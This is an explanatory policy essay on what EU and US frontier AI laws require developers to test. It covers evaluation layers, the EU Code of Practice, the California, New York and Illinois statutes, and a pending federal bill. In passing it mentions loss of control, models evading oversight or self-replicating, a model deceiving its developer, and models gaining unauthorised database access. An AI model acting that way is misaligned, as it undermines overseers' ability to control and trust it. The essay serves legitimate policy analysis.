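# What Legally Required Tests of Frontier AI Models Leave Out

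## Model testing and the three layers of evaluation

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. The best-known families are OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Each can write, program, translate and answer questions on most subjects. Laws usually identify such models by the computing power used to train them. The European Union and several US states now require the companies that build them to assess the dangers they pose. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate models that carry what the Act calls systemic risk. Developers also act on test results for their own reasons, and the same paper notes that leading developers have tied their release decisions to capability thresholds.

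Most of this testing examines the model alone to determine whether it could help someone cause a catastrophe. Much less of it examines the model's effects on its users or the institutions around them. People disagree about whether the law should require more, and the disagreement depends on what a few terms mean.

### Models, products and evaluations

People usually use an AI model through a product. The model is a trained network that takes in text or images and returns output; a product such as ChatGPT adds standing instructions, filters, search tools and an interface. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses "model" for the component considered apart from deployment and "system" for a model within an application, though usage varies and many writers call a model plus its filters a system. The company that builds the model is the developer (the "provider"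 in EU law). An organisation that uses it in its own product or work is a deployer, and one company can be both. The difference between a model and a system matters for testing because the same model can underlie a homework helper and a hospital's note-taking tool, and a test of the model alone doesn't include the pupils or nurses who use them.

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, defines evaluation as measuring an AI system's performance or impact. Some evaluations are exploratory, meaning that a tester tries out the system to see what they find. The others follow four steps. The tester chooses a target, usually a risk of harm, turns it into something observable, measures that, and judges the result against a standard. For example, a tester can't observe bias directly, so they might ask an image generator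 for a hundred pictures of doctors and count the men. Deciding whether eighty men in a hundred is acceptable requires a separate judgement.

Many tests fail when they translate a risk into something observable. Weidinger and colleagues cite a test of harmful stereotyping that scored associations between pairs of words, among them "Norwegian" and "salmon". Such a test lacks construct validity, meaning that it does not measure the concept it is meant to measure. The standard for judging results needs as much care. For dangerous capabilities, *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, focuses on added risk, or what an attacker can do with the model beyond what the attacker's existing tools allow. A high score on a chemistry test means little without that comparison.

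### The three layers

The framework that Weidinger and colleagues propose borrows from safety engineering and sorts evaluations by their target. In industries that handled hazardous materials in constrained settings, engineers could study how each component might fail and treat the combined results as an assessment of the whole plant. This works badly when people and software interact freely, because the interaction can cause harm even when every part works as designed. On this view, whether a capability is dangerous depends on who uses it, for what purpose and in what surroundings. Each layer of evaluation takes in more of those surroundings than the one before.

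**Capability evaluation** targets the model and its technical parts, including its outputs, training data and filters. The usual methods are benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule), human ratings of outputs, and adversarial testing or "red teaming", in which people or other models try to provoke harmful output. Developers can run these tests before release, repeat them cheaply, and use them to steer training. But a benchmark covers only what its makers anticipated, and red teamers are limited by their imagination and skill, so new failures typically appear once the public starts using a system. A bad score can also mislead, because a model that fails a test may still have the ability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes this as the difference between competence and performance. Even a flawless capability test would not establish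 whether anyone comes to harm.

**Human-interaction evaluation** examines the people who use a model and the results they get with it. Researchers run controlled behavioural experiments, study users of a particular product, or monitor how people use a deployed system. A test that involves people does not necessarily belong in this layer. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of Google asking experts to judge whether two versions of its Gemini model could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The experts assessed the model's answers, but the test did not measure whether those answers would help someone develop a weapon. Human uplift studies address that question by comparing how well people do a task with and without the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats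 them as a kind of field test especially relevant to malicious use. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

Tightly controlled experiments in these studies isolate a cause but may not resemble ordinary use, while monitoring captures ordinary use but rarely shows what caused an effect. Samples tend to be small and drawn from educated people in rich countries. The studies can also miss harms that affect each user only slightly and effects that depend on millions of people using the same system.

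**Systemic-impact evaluation** examines the larger structures around a model, such as an economy, a school system or a river that cools a data centre. It can also examine something as small as how one clinic's care changes after it adopts a model. Some effects exist only at this layer. If every student drafts essays with the same model, each essay may be fine while the essays as a group grow more alike. This layer also includes people who never use the technology, a group the Singapore Consensus estimates at 6.8 billion.

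The methods are pilot studies, impact assessments before or after release, and forecasts. Weidinger and colleagues describe the limits of each. An effect found in a small pilot can disappear or reverse once everyone adopts the tool. Assessments after release can't easily establish cause, and their evidence comes too late to influence the release. Forecasts depend on assumptions, and a study can estimate which jobs overlap with a model's abilities without showing whether the workers will become more productive or lose their jobs.

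The layers also suggest how to divide the work of evaluation, which matters for any law addressed mainly to developers. In a companion article, *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, Weidinger and Isaac (2023) say developers are well placed to test capabilities, application makers and designated public authorities to study users, and governments and other outside bodies to assess effects on society. They call the responsibility shared, and no layer belongs wholly to one party.

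### Misinformation at each layer

Weidinger and colleagues apply the whole framework to one risk, misinformation. At the capability layer, a tester can measure how often a model's statements are false by checking them against Wikipedia or by using a benchmark such as TruthfulQA, whose questions are designed to elicit falsehoods common in human writing. But falsehood is a poor measure of how misleading an output is. A generated video of a cat scuba diving fools nobody, and a genuine photograph can fool many people if its caption is wrong. Testers therefore also score how realistic an output looks, though critics have found that automated realism scores match human perception poorly.

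At the human-interaction layer, experimenters test whether participants can tell synthetic content from human work, and whether exposure to it shifts their beliefs. Results vary with the audience, and one study found that people were better at spotting deepfake videos when the synthetic person matched their own demographic group. Remedies can also have side effects. Earlier research on misinformation found that labelling some items as false made unlabelled items seem more credible. Weidinger and colleagues want researchers to check whether labels on AI-generated content do the same, which tests of the model's outputs could not reveal.

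At the systemic-impact layer, evaluators study whole populations. They might ask whether trust in news media is falling, or how much online content is synthetic and misleading. One study compared activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, between places with more and less access to a generative AI system, to see whether people were contributing less to shared knowledge. Researchers can try to foresee such effects, but they can observe them only after people adopt the technology.

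Findings from different layers can disagree. A model that often makes mistakes may mislead few people if the product built on it shows sources and users check them, while a more accurate model may do more damage because people have stopped checking its answers.

Weidinger and colleagues do not rank the three layers by importance, and evaluators can work on all of them at once. An economist can study the effects of a comparable older technology before a model exists, and an engineer can audit training data long after release. The boundaries between the layers are gradual. Red teaming measures capability, but a researcher who records how much trouble the red teamer had is also learning about human interaction. Energy use per query is a property of the model, while the effect of that demand on a local grid is a systemic impact. Tests in realistic settings can still be capability tests. *Open-World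 Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) covers long tasks that AI agents carry out, often on live services among real users, to measure what the agents can do.

### Counting the evaluations

Weidinger and colleagues also tried to find out how much work existed at each layer. They and their reviewers gathered every safety evaluation of generative AI they knew of up to 10 October 2023. A paper or online report qualified if it reported results on a generative system and contained an evaluation, meaning either a set of inputs with a metric or the use of a method such as red teaming or a user study. They then coded each item by type of output, area of risk and layer. According to the figures Weidinger and Isaac published, capability evaluations made up 85.6% of the total, human-interaction evaluations 9.1% and systemic-impact evaluations 5.3%.

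"Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems" identified three gaps in existing evaluations. The first was a context gap, because too little work examined users and society. The second was a coverage gap, because whole areas of risk had too few tests and the tests in other areas were narrow. For example, of 83 evaluations of how models represent social groups, 17% dealt with associations between binary gender and occupation. The third gap concerned media. Three quarters of the evaluations covered text, four covered audio, and none covered video.

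The percentages are only a rough guide because the collection depended on which evaluations one group happened to know. It gave every published evaluation the same weight, whether a quick benchmark or a long field study, and could not include the user testing that companies do but seldom disclose. A year later, *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) repeated the survey more systematically, using keyword searches of academic databases and a cut-off of 15 December 2023. It reviewed more than 200 evaluations, in English only, and found the same three gaps. The context gap varied by type of harm, with studies of users and society more common for socioeconomic and environmental harms and for harms to human autonomy.

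No later survey appears to have repeated the count by layer. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, published in November 2026, still cites work from 2023 for the claim that evaluators neglect human interaction and systemic impact. The largest newer count, by Reuel and colleagues, cannot update the 2023 shares because it deliberately left out effects on people and society. The researchers scored 186 reports that developers issued with their models, and 248 sources published after release, for the detail they gave on seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental impact. On a scale from 0 (nothing reported) to 3 (enough detail to interpret the result), developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64. Part of that difference probably comes from the sampling, since the researchers found many of the outside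 studies by searching for evaluations of those topics, while a developer's report scored zero on any topic it left out. The study does show thin reporting on properties that developers could often check without involving users.

Other recent counts are consistent with this but don't settle the matter. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% tested only for risks their makers had defined in advance and 79% relied mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates. Those figures describe the quality of one method, not how often it is used compared with others. The closest thing to a recent count by type covers a small field, papers on AI agents for social good. *Whose Good, Whose Place?* (2026) found 36 conceptual studies, 30 simulations, 12 offline benchmarks, 11 user studies and 5 field studies. It seems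 safe to believe that studies of users and of society remain the minority, but the 85.6% figure is more than three years old and may not be current.

### Systemic impact and systemic risk

The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" for large-scale risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. This legal category is different from the systemic-impact layer, which is one of three places to look for evidence about a danger. A single danger can call for evidence from all three layers. Weidinger and colleagues illustrate this with hazardous information. A tester can check whether a model will produce harmful biological instructions, observe how much difficulty people have in acting on them, or model how the resulting hazard would spread. A developer that did only the first would be assessing a systemic risk only at the capability layer.

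*Bench-2-CoP* (2025) sorted 194,955 questions from widely used benchmarks by the model capabilities and behavioural tendencies that the EU rules associate with systemic risk. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. Although the model layer has by far the most evaluations, none of these benchmark questions concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development, which are among the dangers that most concern regulators. Developers and outside evaluators run specialised tests for such dangers, but the study did not include them.

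## What frontier AI laws require developers to test

Among the EU and US laws on frontier models, only the EU's AI Act requires developers to test their models. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise the risk assessments they make under it, but these states' laws don't specify any tests. Illinois also requires a yearly outside audit of whether the developer complied with the law.

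The regimes still have a lot in common. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) compares six state bills with the EU's Code of Practice, the voluntary commitments that AI companies signed in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal by Anthropic. Under all nine, developers adopt a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess the risks of their models and act to reduce them. The regimes differ more in which harms they cover. The state bills cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control, and most also cover loss of control over the model itself. They cover these harms only when the damage would be very large. The EU also covers harms such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

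### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US statutes. The European Commission can also designate models trained with less computation. Developers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

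The Article doesn't explain how to do any of this, so the EU published a Code of Practice in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a developer can show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements. Following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance.

**Risks.** Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, name four risks that every signatory must assess, a choice that critics contested during the drafting:

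- attacks or accidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials;
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, meaning the deliberate distortion of beliefs or behaviour across large populations or among powerful decision-makers.

The Code treats the four risks as already meeting the legal definition of systemic risk. Signatories must also look for other risks that meet it.

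The developer tests the model, not the products other companies build on it. But it must set the model up with the kinds of tools and supporting software it expects people to use, try at least as hard as a realistic attacker would to bring out dangerous abilities, and check whether its safeguards withstand attempts to get round them. The Code requires tests to have external validity, the degree to which a result holds outside the test setting. A developer can show this by documenting how the test conditions differ from the real world, which is much less demanding than studying real use.

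The developer carries out a full assessment before placing the model on the EU market. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as after a set amount of additional training. It must repeat the full assessment if it learns something that seriously weakens its case for the model's safety. For its most capable models, it normally sends the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months.

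**Testers.** The developer's own staff test the model, and the Code requires independent external evaluators to test it as well. The Act itself does not mandate third-party evaluation, as CSIS points out. An evaluator is independent if it doesn't depend on the developer financially or operationally and is free to reach its own conclusions. A developer can skip outside testing if the model is no more dangerous than one that has already gone through the process, or if the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

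If the risk is unacceptable, the developer cannot proceed until it has made the risk acceptable. It may have to withhold the model, restrict access to it or recall it, then add safeguards and assess the risk again. The developer decides what counts as acceptable, but it must justify that decision to the AI Office in a report that it may redact only where national security law requires. The public may see much less, because developers publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

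### Where the Code reaches beyond capabilities

A developer that follows the Code will mostly produce evidence at the capability layer, but several provisions bring in users and society.

Before testing a model, developers must gather what the Code calls model-independent information, evidence about a risk that does not come from one particular model. Measure 3.1 lists eight ways to do this. Most are desk research, such as literature reviews, market analysis and forecasts. The last covers interviews with lay people, surveys, community consultations and other participatory research on how models affect people, including vulnerable groups. A developer could meet part of its duty by asking teenagers or their parents how chatbots have affected them. But the methods listed are only examples, so it could do a literature review instead.

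Measure 3.2, on model evaluations, is similar. Samwald and colleagues list human uplift studies among the possible methods, along with question sets, benchmarks, red teaming and simulations. Developers must use state-of-the-art methods that suit the risk, and include some open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour. If experts came to regard uplift studies as the state of the art for biological risk, a developer that relied on multiple-choice questions would find that choice hard to defend. The Code doesn't specify when uplift studies would reach that status.

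Measure 3.5 requires developers to carry out post-market monitoring, which means gathering information about a model after its release. The suggested methods include collecting feedback from users, talking regularly to affected groups, watching public forums for patterns of use, and supporting academic research on the model's effects. A developer that runs its own products must monitor the model inside them, so OpenAI, for example, could not monitor only the bare model behind ChatGPT. The monitoring must cover "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". A propensity is something a model tends to do, and an affordance is something its set-up allows it to do, such as browsing the web. The "and/or" appears to let a developer concentrate on the model's behaviour and learn little about what happens to its users.

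The same measure requires developers to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. Developers can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days. These provisions could support research at any layer, but a researcher studying how a model affects its users would need participants or usage data as well as access to the model.

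The Code is broadest in the list of risks that a developer must consider at the start. Appendix 1.1 sets out five types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Its examples include public mental health, discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, economic security, the environment, democratic processes and the concentration of power. The list covers all but a few of the topics that researchers study at the human-interaction and systemic-impact layers, but the next step determines how many of them remain.

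### How the definition of systemic risk filters out other harms

Developers draw up a list of candidate risks from Appendix 1.1, examine the nature and sources of each, and then decide which are systemic. A systemic risk has three essential characteristics, which the Code takes from the Act. It is specific to "high-impact capabilities", it has a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact can spread at scale through the companies and products that depend on the model. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.

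The first characteristic excludes the most risks. For example, a model that ranks job applications might mark down candidates with foreign names. The harm is serious, and it could affect many people if thousands of employers used the model. But much weaker models can discriminate in the same way, so a developer can argue that the risk isn't specific to the most advanced capabilities. The same argument applies to emotional dependence on a chatbot, which a person can develop with an old or small model. If the argument succeeds, the Code doesn't require the developer to analyse the risk further, even though discrimination and public mental health both appear in Appendix 1.1.

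Samwald and colleagues also list features that contribute to a systemic risk, including that the danger grows with the number of people a model reaches. Many social harms would fit this description, but a contributing feature can't replace an essential one, so a harm that comes entirely from a model's popularity still doesn't qualify as a systemic risk.

The definition arguably allows a broader reading. The Code asks developers to resolve doubts about the appendix in good faith, considering how likely and how severe the harm is. Its list of possible sources of systemic risk includes discriminatory bias and the number of end users. The risk could also qualify if a developer found that its newest model encourages dependence in a way that older ones could not, perhaps because it remembers months of conversation. And a developer can't drop a risk silently, because its report to the AI Office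 must describe how it identified systemic risks, which would give an official who disagreed something to question.

This filter doesn't apply to the four specified risks, which the Code always treats as systemic. A developer therefore can't avoid assessing the risk of cyberattacks by pointing out that older models can also write malicious software.

### Harmful manipulation, from identification to release

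Of the Code's specified risks, harmful manipulation depends most obviously on how people respond to a model, so it is a good case for checking how much evidence from people the Code requires.

Since the risk is already on the list, a developer starts by writing scenarios. One might involve a political group using the model to hold long, personalised conversations with voters who don't realise they are talking to a machine. This closely fits the Code's description of the risk, which mentions extended interactions, personalised targeting and people who can't reasonably detect the influence.

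The developer then gathers background evidence, such as research on persuasion and records of earlier influence campaigns, and evaluates the model. It could recruit participants, have some of them discuss a political question with the model, and compare the change in their opinions with the change in a control group's. It could instead ask the model to persuade another AI model playing a voter, or have experts grade the model's arguments. Only the experiment with participants would be a human-interaction evaluation. The Code permits any of these methods as long as they are state of the art and appropriate to the risk.

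Next, the developer describes how the harm might occur and estimates its probability and severity. The estimate can be a range of numbers or a label such as "moderate".

The release decision depends on risk tiers, which are levels of danger that the developer defines in advance. Under Measure 4.1, the tiers for a specified risk must be measurable, and at least one must lie above the level that the model has reached. The tiers must also be based on model capabilities, to which the developer may add the model's propensities, estimates of risk or other suitable measures. The summary by artificialintelligenceact.eu misleadingly presents capabilities, propensities and risk calculations as alternatives.

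This rule allows evidence from users but does not require it. A developer could set a tier at the point where a model persuades people as effectively as a professional campaigner. That is a capability, and the obvious way to measure it is an experiment with people. But the developer could instead set the tier at a certain score in simulated debates, with no human participants. Evidence about society has a weaker position, because a fall in public trust in elections could not define a tier by itself. The developer could add such evidence as a further measure, and its final judgement would have to take into account any it had collected during its analysis, but nothing obliges it to make release depend on the result.

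Before deciding whether the risk is acceptable, the developer must include a safety margin in case testers failed to bring out the model's full abilities, the model improves after the assessment, or users get round its safeguards. If the risk is acceptable with that margin, the developer can release the model. Otherwise it must reduce the risk and repeat the assessment. If signs of a real manipulation campaign after release undermine the original justification, the developer must update its report and reassess the model.

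For risks outside the four, a developer can use criteria other than capability tiers where tiers are unsuitable. That would help with harms that are hard to describe as something a model can do. But these risks must first qualify as specific to advanced capabilities, and the harms that most need other criteria often don't qualify.

### EU enforcement powers since August 2026

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

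### California, New York and Illinois

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a substantial amendment in March 2026 (Wiley client alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July 2026. That law also takes effect at the start of 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

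All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and place their main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

**Risks.** The statutes address catastrophic risk. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now has the same definition. Its amended text sets the threshold at 50 people, not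 the 100 that Levi and colleagues give.

The words "single incident" exclude harm that builds up gradually, even if the total is large. If a model slightly worsened the mental health of a million people over a year, the total harm might be far greater than that of an industrial accident, but no single incident would have caused it. The definition also excludes information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form. This is a legal version of the idea that evaluators should measure how much risk a model adds.

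A large developer's framework must explain how it decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. It must also cover safeguards, the security of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and the risks of using the model inside the company. The developer chooses the thresholds and the methods. The legal text would allow it to use human uplift studies, automated benchmarks or the judgement of a panel of experts.

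A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a model. The report must list basic facts such as the model's intended uses and supported languages, and large developers must also summarise their risk assessments and the results. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

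**Testers.** Outside testing is optional in all three states. Developers must describe in their framework how they use third parties and disclose in their transparency report how far those parties were involved. According to CSIS, the original RAISE bill required third-party evaluation, but legislators removed the requirement because of fierce opposition. California legislators added a duty to retain an outside evaluator to SB 53 in July 2025 but dropped it from the final text. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) described the bill as taking "a very light-touch approach" that relied on transparency.

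If a test shows that a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, none of the three statutes directly forbids releasing it. The developer must do whatever its own framework prescribes for that result. In New York, a developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A developer can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The laws hold developers to their stated plans but put little direct pressure on them to make those plans demanding. Public criticism is supposed to provide some of the pressure that the laws don't, and the ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk helps critics trust what developers publish.

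Illinois also requires large developers, from 2028, to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance with the Act and their internal controls. The auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report. An earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* as engrossed, barred the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other and prohibited fees that depended on the result. Auditing compliance is different from evaluating the model, because an auditor could confirm that a company ran every test in its framework without running any tests itself or judging whether the framework included the right ones.

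### Incident reports

Every regime also requires developers to report certain events, and the definitions differ more here than in the rules on testing. Under the Code, a developer has two days to report that its model led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten days for a death. It has fifteen days for serious harm to someone's physical or mental health, to property, or to the environment, and for breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The model's role can be indirect, and a reasonable suspicion that it caused the harm is enough to require a report.

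The three states use the narrower category of a "critical safety incident". This covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by theft of or tampering with its weights, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk. Developers have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

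If a person died by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot, and the developer suspected with reasonable likelihood that its model had contributed to the death, the Code would require a report within ten days. The same death would not count as a critical safety incident in California, New York or Illinois unless it also involved a loss of control or one of the other listed events. The California legislature found in SB 53 that incident reporting allows monitoring of AI's effects after deployment, but the bill's definition of a critical safety incident covers only a small part of those effects.

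Unlike an evaluation, an incident report describes a single case, usually without a comparison group, and depends on someone noticing the harm and connecting it to the model. But the Code requires developers to investigate the causes of serious incidents and use what they learn in assessing risk, so reports about individual users can lead to new tests.

The table sorts the duties by layer. It includes incident reports because they are often the only compulsory source of evidence beyond the model.

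| Layer | EU Code of Practice | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | **Required:** state-of-the-art evaluations before release, tests of safeguards, and risk tiers defined by capabilities | **Required:** a published method for judging whether a model has catastrophic capabilities, and a summary of the results. No particular test |
| Human interaction | **Required:** reports of deaths and serious harm to health. **Optional:** human uplift studies, surveys, consultations and user feedback | **Required:** reports of deaths and injuries from catastrophic risks, weight theft or loss of control. No studies of users |
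| Systemic impact | **Required:** considering risks to rights, democracy and society when listing possible systemic risks; reports of serious disruption to infrastructure. **Optional:** research on effects with academics and affected groups | **Required:** reports of catastrophic harm. No studies of society |

The Code requires post-market monitoring but gives developers considerable freedom to choose which layer to examine, so this monitoring does not fit into one row.

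### Pending bills and federal testing

The most ambitious US proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026 and which has not become law. It defines catastrophic risk almost as the states do, with the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, but adds cyber weapons. It would require large developers to publish a framework and undergo a yearly compliance audit like the one in Illinois. It also defines critical safety incidents more broadly than the states do, counting theft of a model's weights or loss of control even if nobody is hurt.

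The bill's main innovation is to make the largest companies hire an independent verification organisation, a private body with a federal licence. This would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The organisation would judge whether the developer's framework, monitoring and safeguards were adequate, not only whether the company followed its own rules. The standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. To get a licence, an organisation would have to submit a plan setting out its benchmarks and methods, and the Commerce Department would have to find the plan adequate. The verifier would report at least every six months and could call for corrections.

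A bad test result would also have more serious consequences than under state law. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only after a new finding.

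The FRONTIER Act would therefore make oversight much stronger but not much broader. The bill would allow human uplift studies if a verifier decided it needed them to judge a biological risk. But the verifier's mandate would cover discrimination, dependence or effects on elections only where they contributed to a catastrophe as the bill defines it. The bill would also stop states from imposing their own transparency, auditing or incident reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risk. According to the summary, this provision targets the California, New York and Illinois laws. States could still regulate how businesses and individuals use AI, and could keep laws that protect children.

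Bills in other states differ on whether developers must use outside evaluators. CSIS reported that, as of June 2026, a Massachusetts Senate bill, S. 2630, followed California and New York in making outside evaluation optional and requiring developers only to disclose whether they used it. Michigan's H.B. 4668 would require outside evaluation, but was not close to passing.

The federal government already tests some models before release, under agreements with their developers. By June 2026, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to examine their models' capabilities and implications for national security. The government's interest grew after April, when Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could find software vulnerabilities by itself. The White House briefly considered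 a mandatory review, and one senior official spoke of releasing models only after developers had proved them safe. The executive order issued in June set up a voluntary scheme instead, so developers can decline to take part without breaking any federal testing requirement.

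## The case for limiting required tests to catastrophic capabilities

Some supporters of frontier AI laws think legislators were right to confine developers' duties mostly to catastrophic risk. They don't deny that chatbots can harm their users or that AI can damage institutions. They think these harms need different laws or can wait for better evidence, while a few dangers require action before a model's release. No single author makes the whole case. Its parts come from California's expert report on frontier AI, from defenders of SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, and from critics of broad impact assessments such as the policy writer Dean Ball. Put together, the argument is:

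1. Some harms are so large or so permanent that society can't afford to discover them by releasing a model and watching what happens.
2. Before release, only the developer has the model, so only the developer can test it or let others test it.
3. A dangerous capability is a property of the model, so testers can look for it at that point.
4. Legislators can state a duty to look for a few such capabilities clearly, and regulators can enforce it.
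5. Most other harms depend on what deployers and users do with the model, which the developer can't foresee.

### Irreversible harms

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety testing, yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. He then asked three academic and policy leaders for advice. Their working group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), became the basis for SB 53. The report warns that powerful AI without safeguards could cause severe and sometimes irreversible harm, though experts disagree about how likely this is. It argues that governments can act before anyone has observed the harm, just as people can predict that a nuclear weapon would be destructive without seeing one explode. Evidence can also come from simulations, adversarial tests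 and the history of other technologies.

One of Bommasani and colleagues' historical cases is the internet, whose designers built it for a small community of people who trusted each other. In 1988 a student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program that was supposed to count the machines online. It spread out of his control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. Academics had been warning about weak security since the 1970s, but policymakers responded to individual incidents and left the underlying design alone. By the time the internet was a commercial network, the flaws were very hard to remove. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that governments may have only a limited time to build safety into AI.

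This is a good reason to look for dangers early, but it applies to more than the harms in the US statutes, because slow harms can also become hard to reverse. A school system that has reorganised its teaching around a chatbot, for example, may struggle to go back.

Drawing on an international scientific review, Bommasani and colleagues reported in June 2025 that the evidence of harm was well established for scams, sexual images made without consent, bias, unreliable answers and privacy violations. For AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, it was growing but still unclear. The US laws therefore focus on the dangers for which the evidence was less established. Supporters can reply that this focus is right because society has been able to learn about scams and bias after release and may not get the same chance with a pandemic. The evidence has also changed since then. In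 *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) note that models have exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

### What developers know before release

Bommasani and colleagues believe AI companies have "the most holistic information" about what their models can do and how dangerous they are. They use tobacco and oil to show that a government that relies on companies to volunteer what they know may learn it decades late. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while the companies funded public statements stressing doubt. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with 63–83% accuracy while the company called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues don't accuse AI companies of the same motives.

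Timing also matters, because nobody can measure a model's effects on society until people use it. A developer can estimate the model's training compute before training begins and test its capabilities once it exists. Bommasani and colleagues discuss this difference in timing, which they call "determination time", as a problem in deciding which companies a law should cover, but it also affects testing. A law can't make release depend on a measurement that is possible only after release, although it can require forecasts or small trials.

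Developers have the model, but the same report describes them as "simply inadequate" on their own at understanding the technology's risks and harms. It calls for outside evaluators as well, because they are more numerous, more varied in background and more independent. This supports requiring developers to give these evaluators access, which most of the US laws leave optional.

The tobacco and oil cases also fit a narrow law badly, because lung cancer and global warming built up over decades and neither would count as the single incident that the state laws require. Bommasani and colleagues themselves conclude from the oil case that policymakers must simulate use at scale, "rather than merely testing individual models", to understand cumulative effects.

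### Testing for a dangerous capability

If a model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, every product built on it may have that ability too. Testers can check for the ability before any of those products exist, but they cannot learn by questioning a model whether teenagers will become lonelier over two years of using it.

Drug regulation shows what testing before release needs to work well. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines systems in which a regulator requires tests and uses the results to decide whether a product can go on sale. A drug regulator knows which molecule it is judging and has a fairly manageable list of things that can go wrong. Scientists have established ways to measure a typical harm, such as liver damage, and estimate its probability, and trials can be large enough to detect it.

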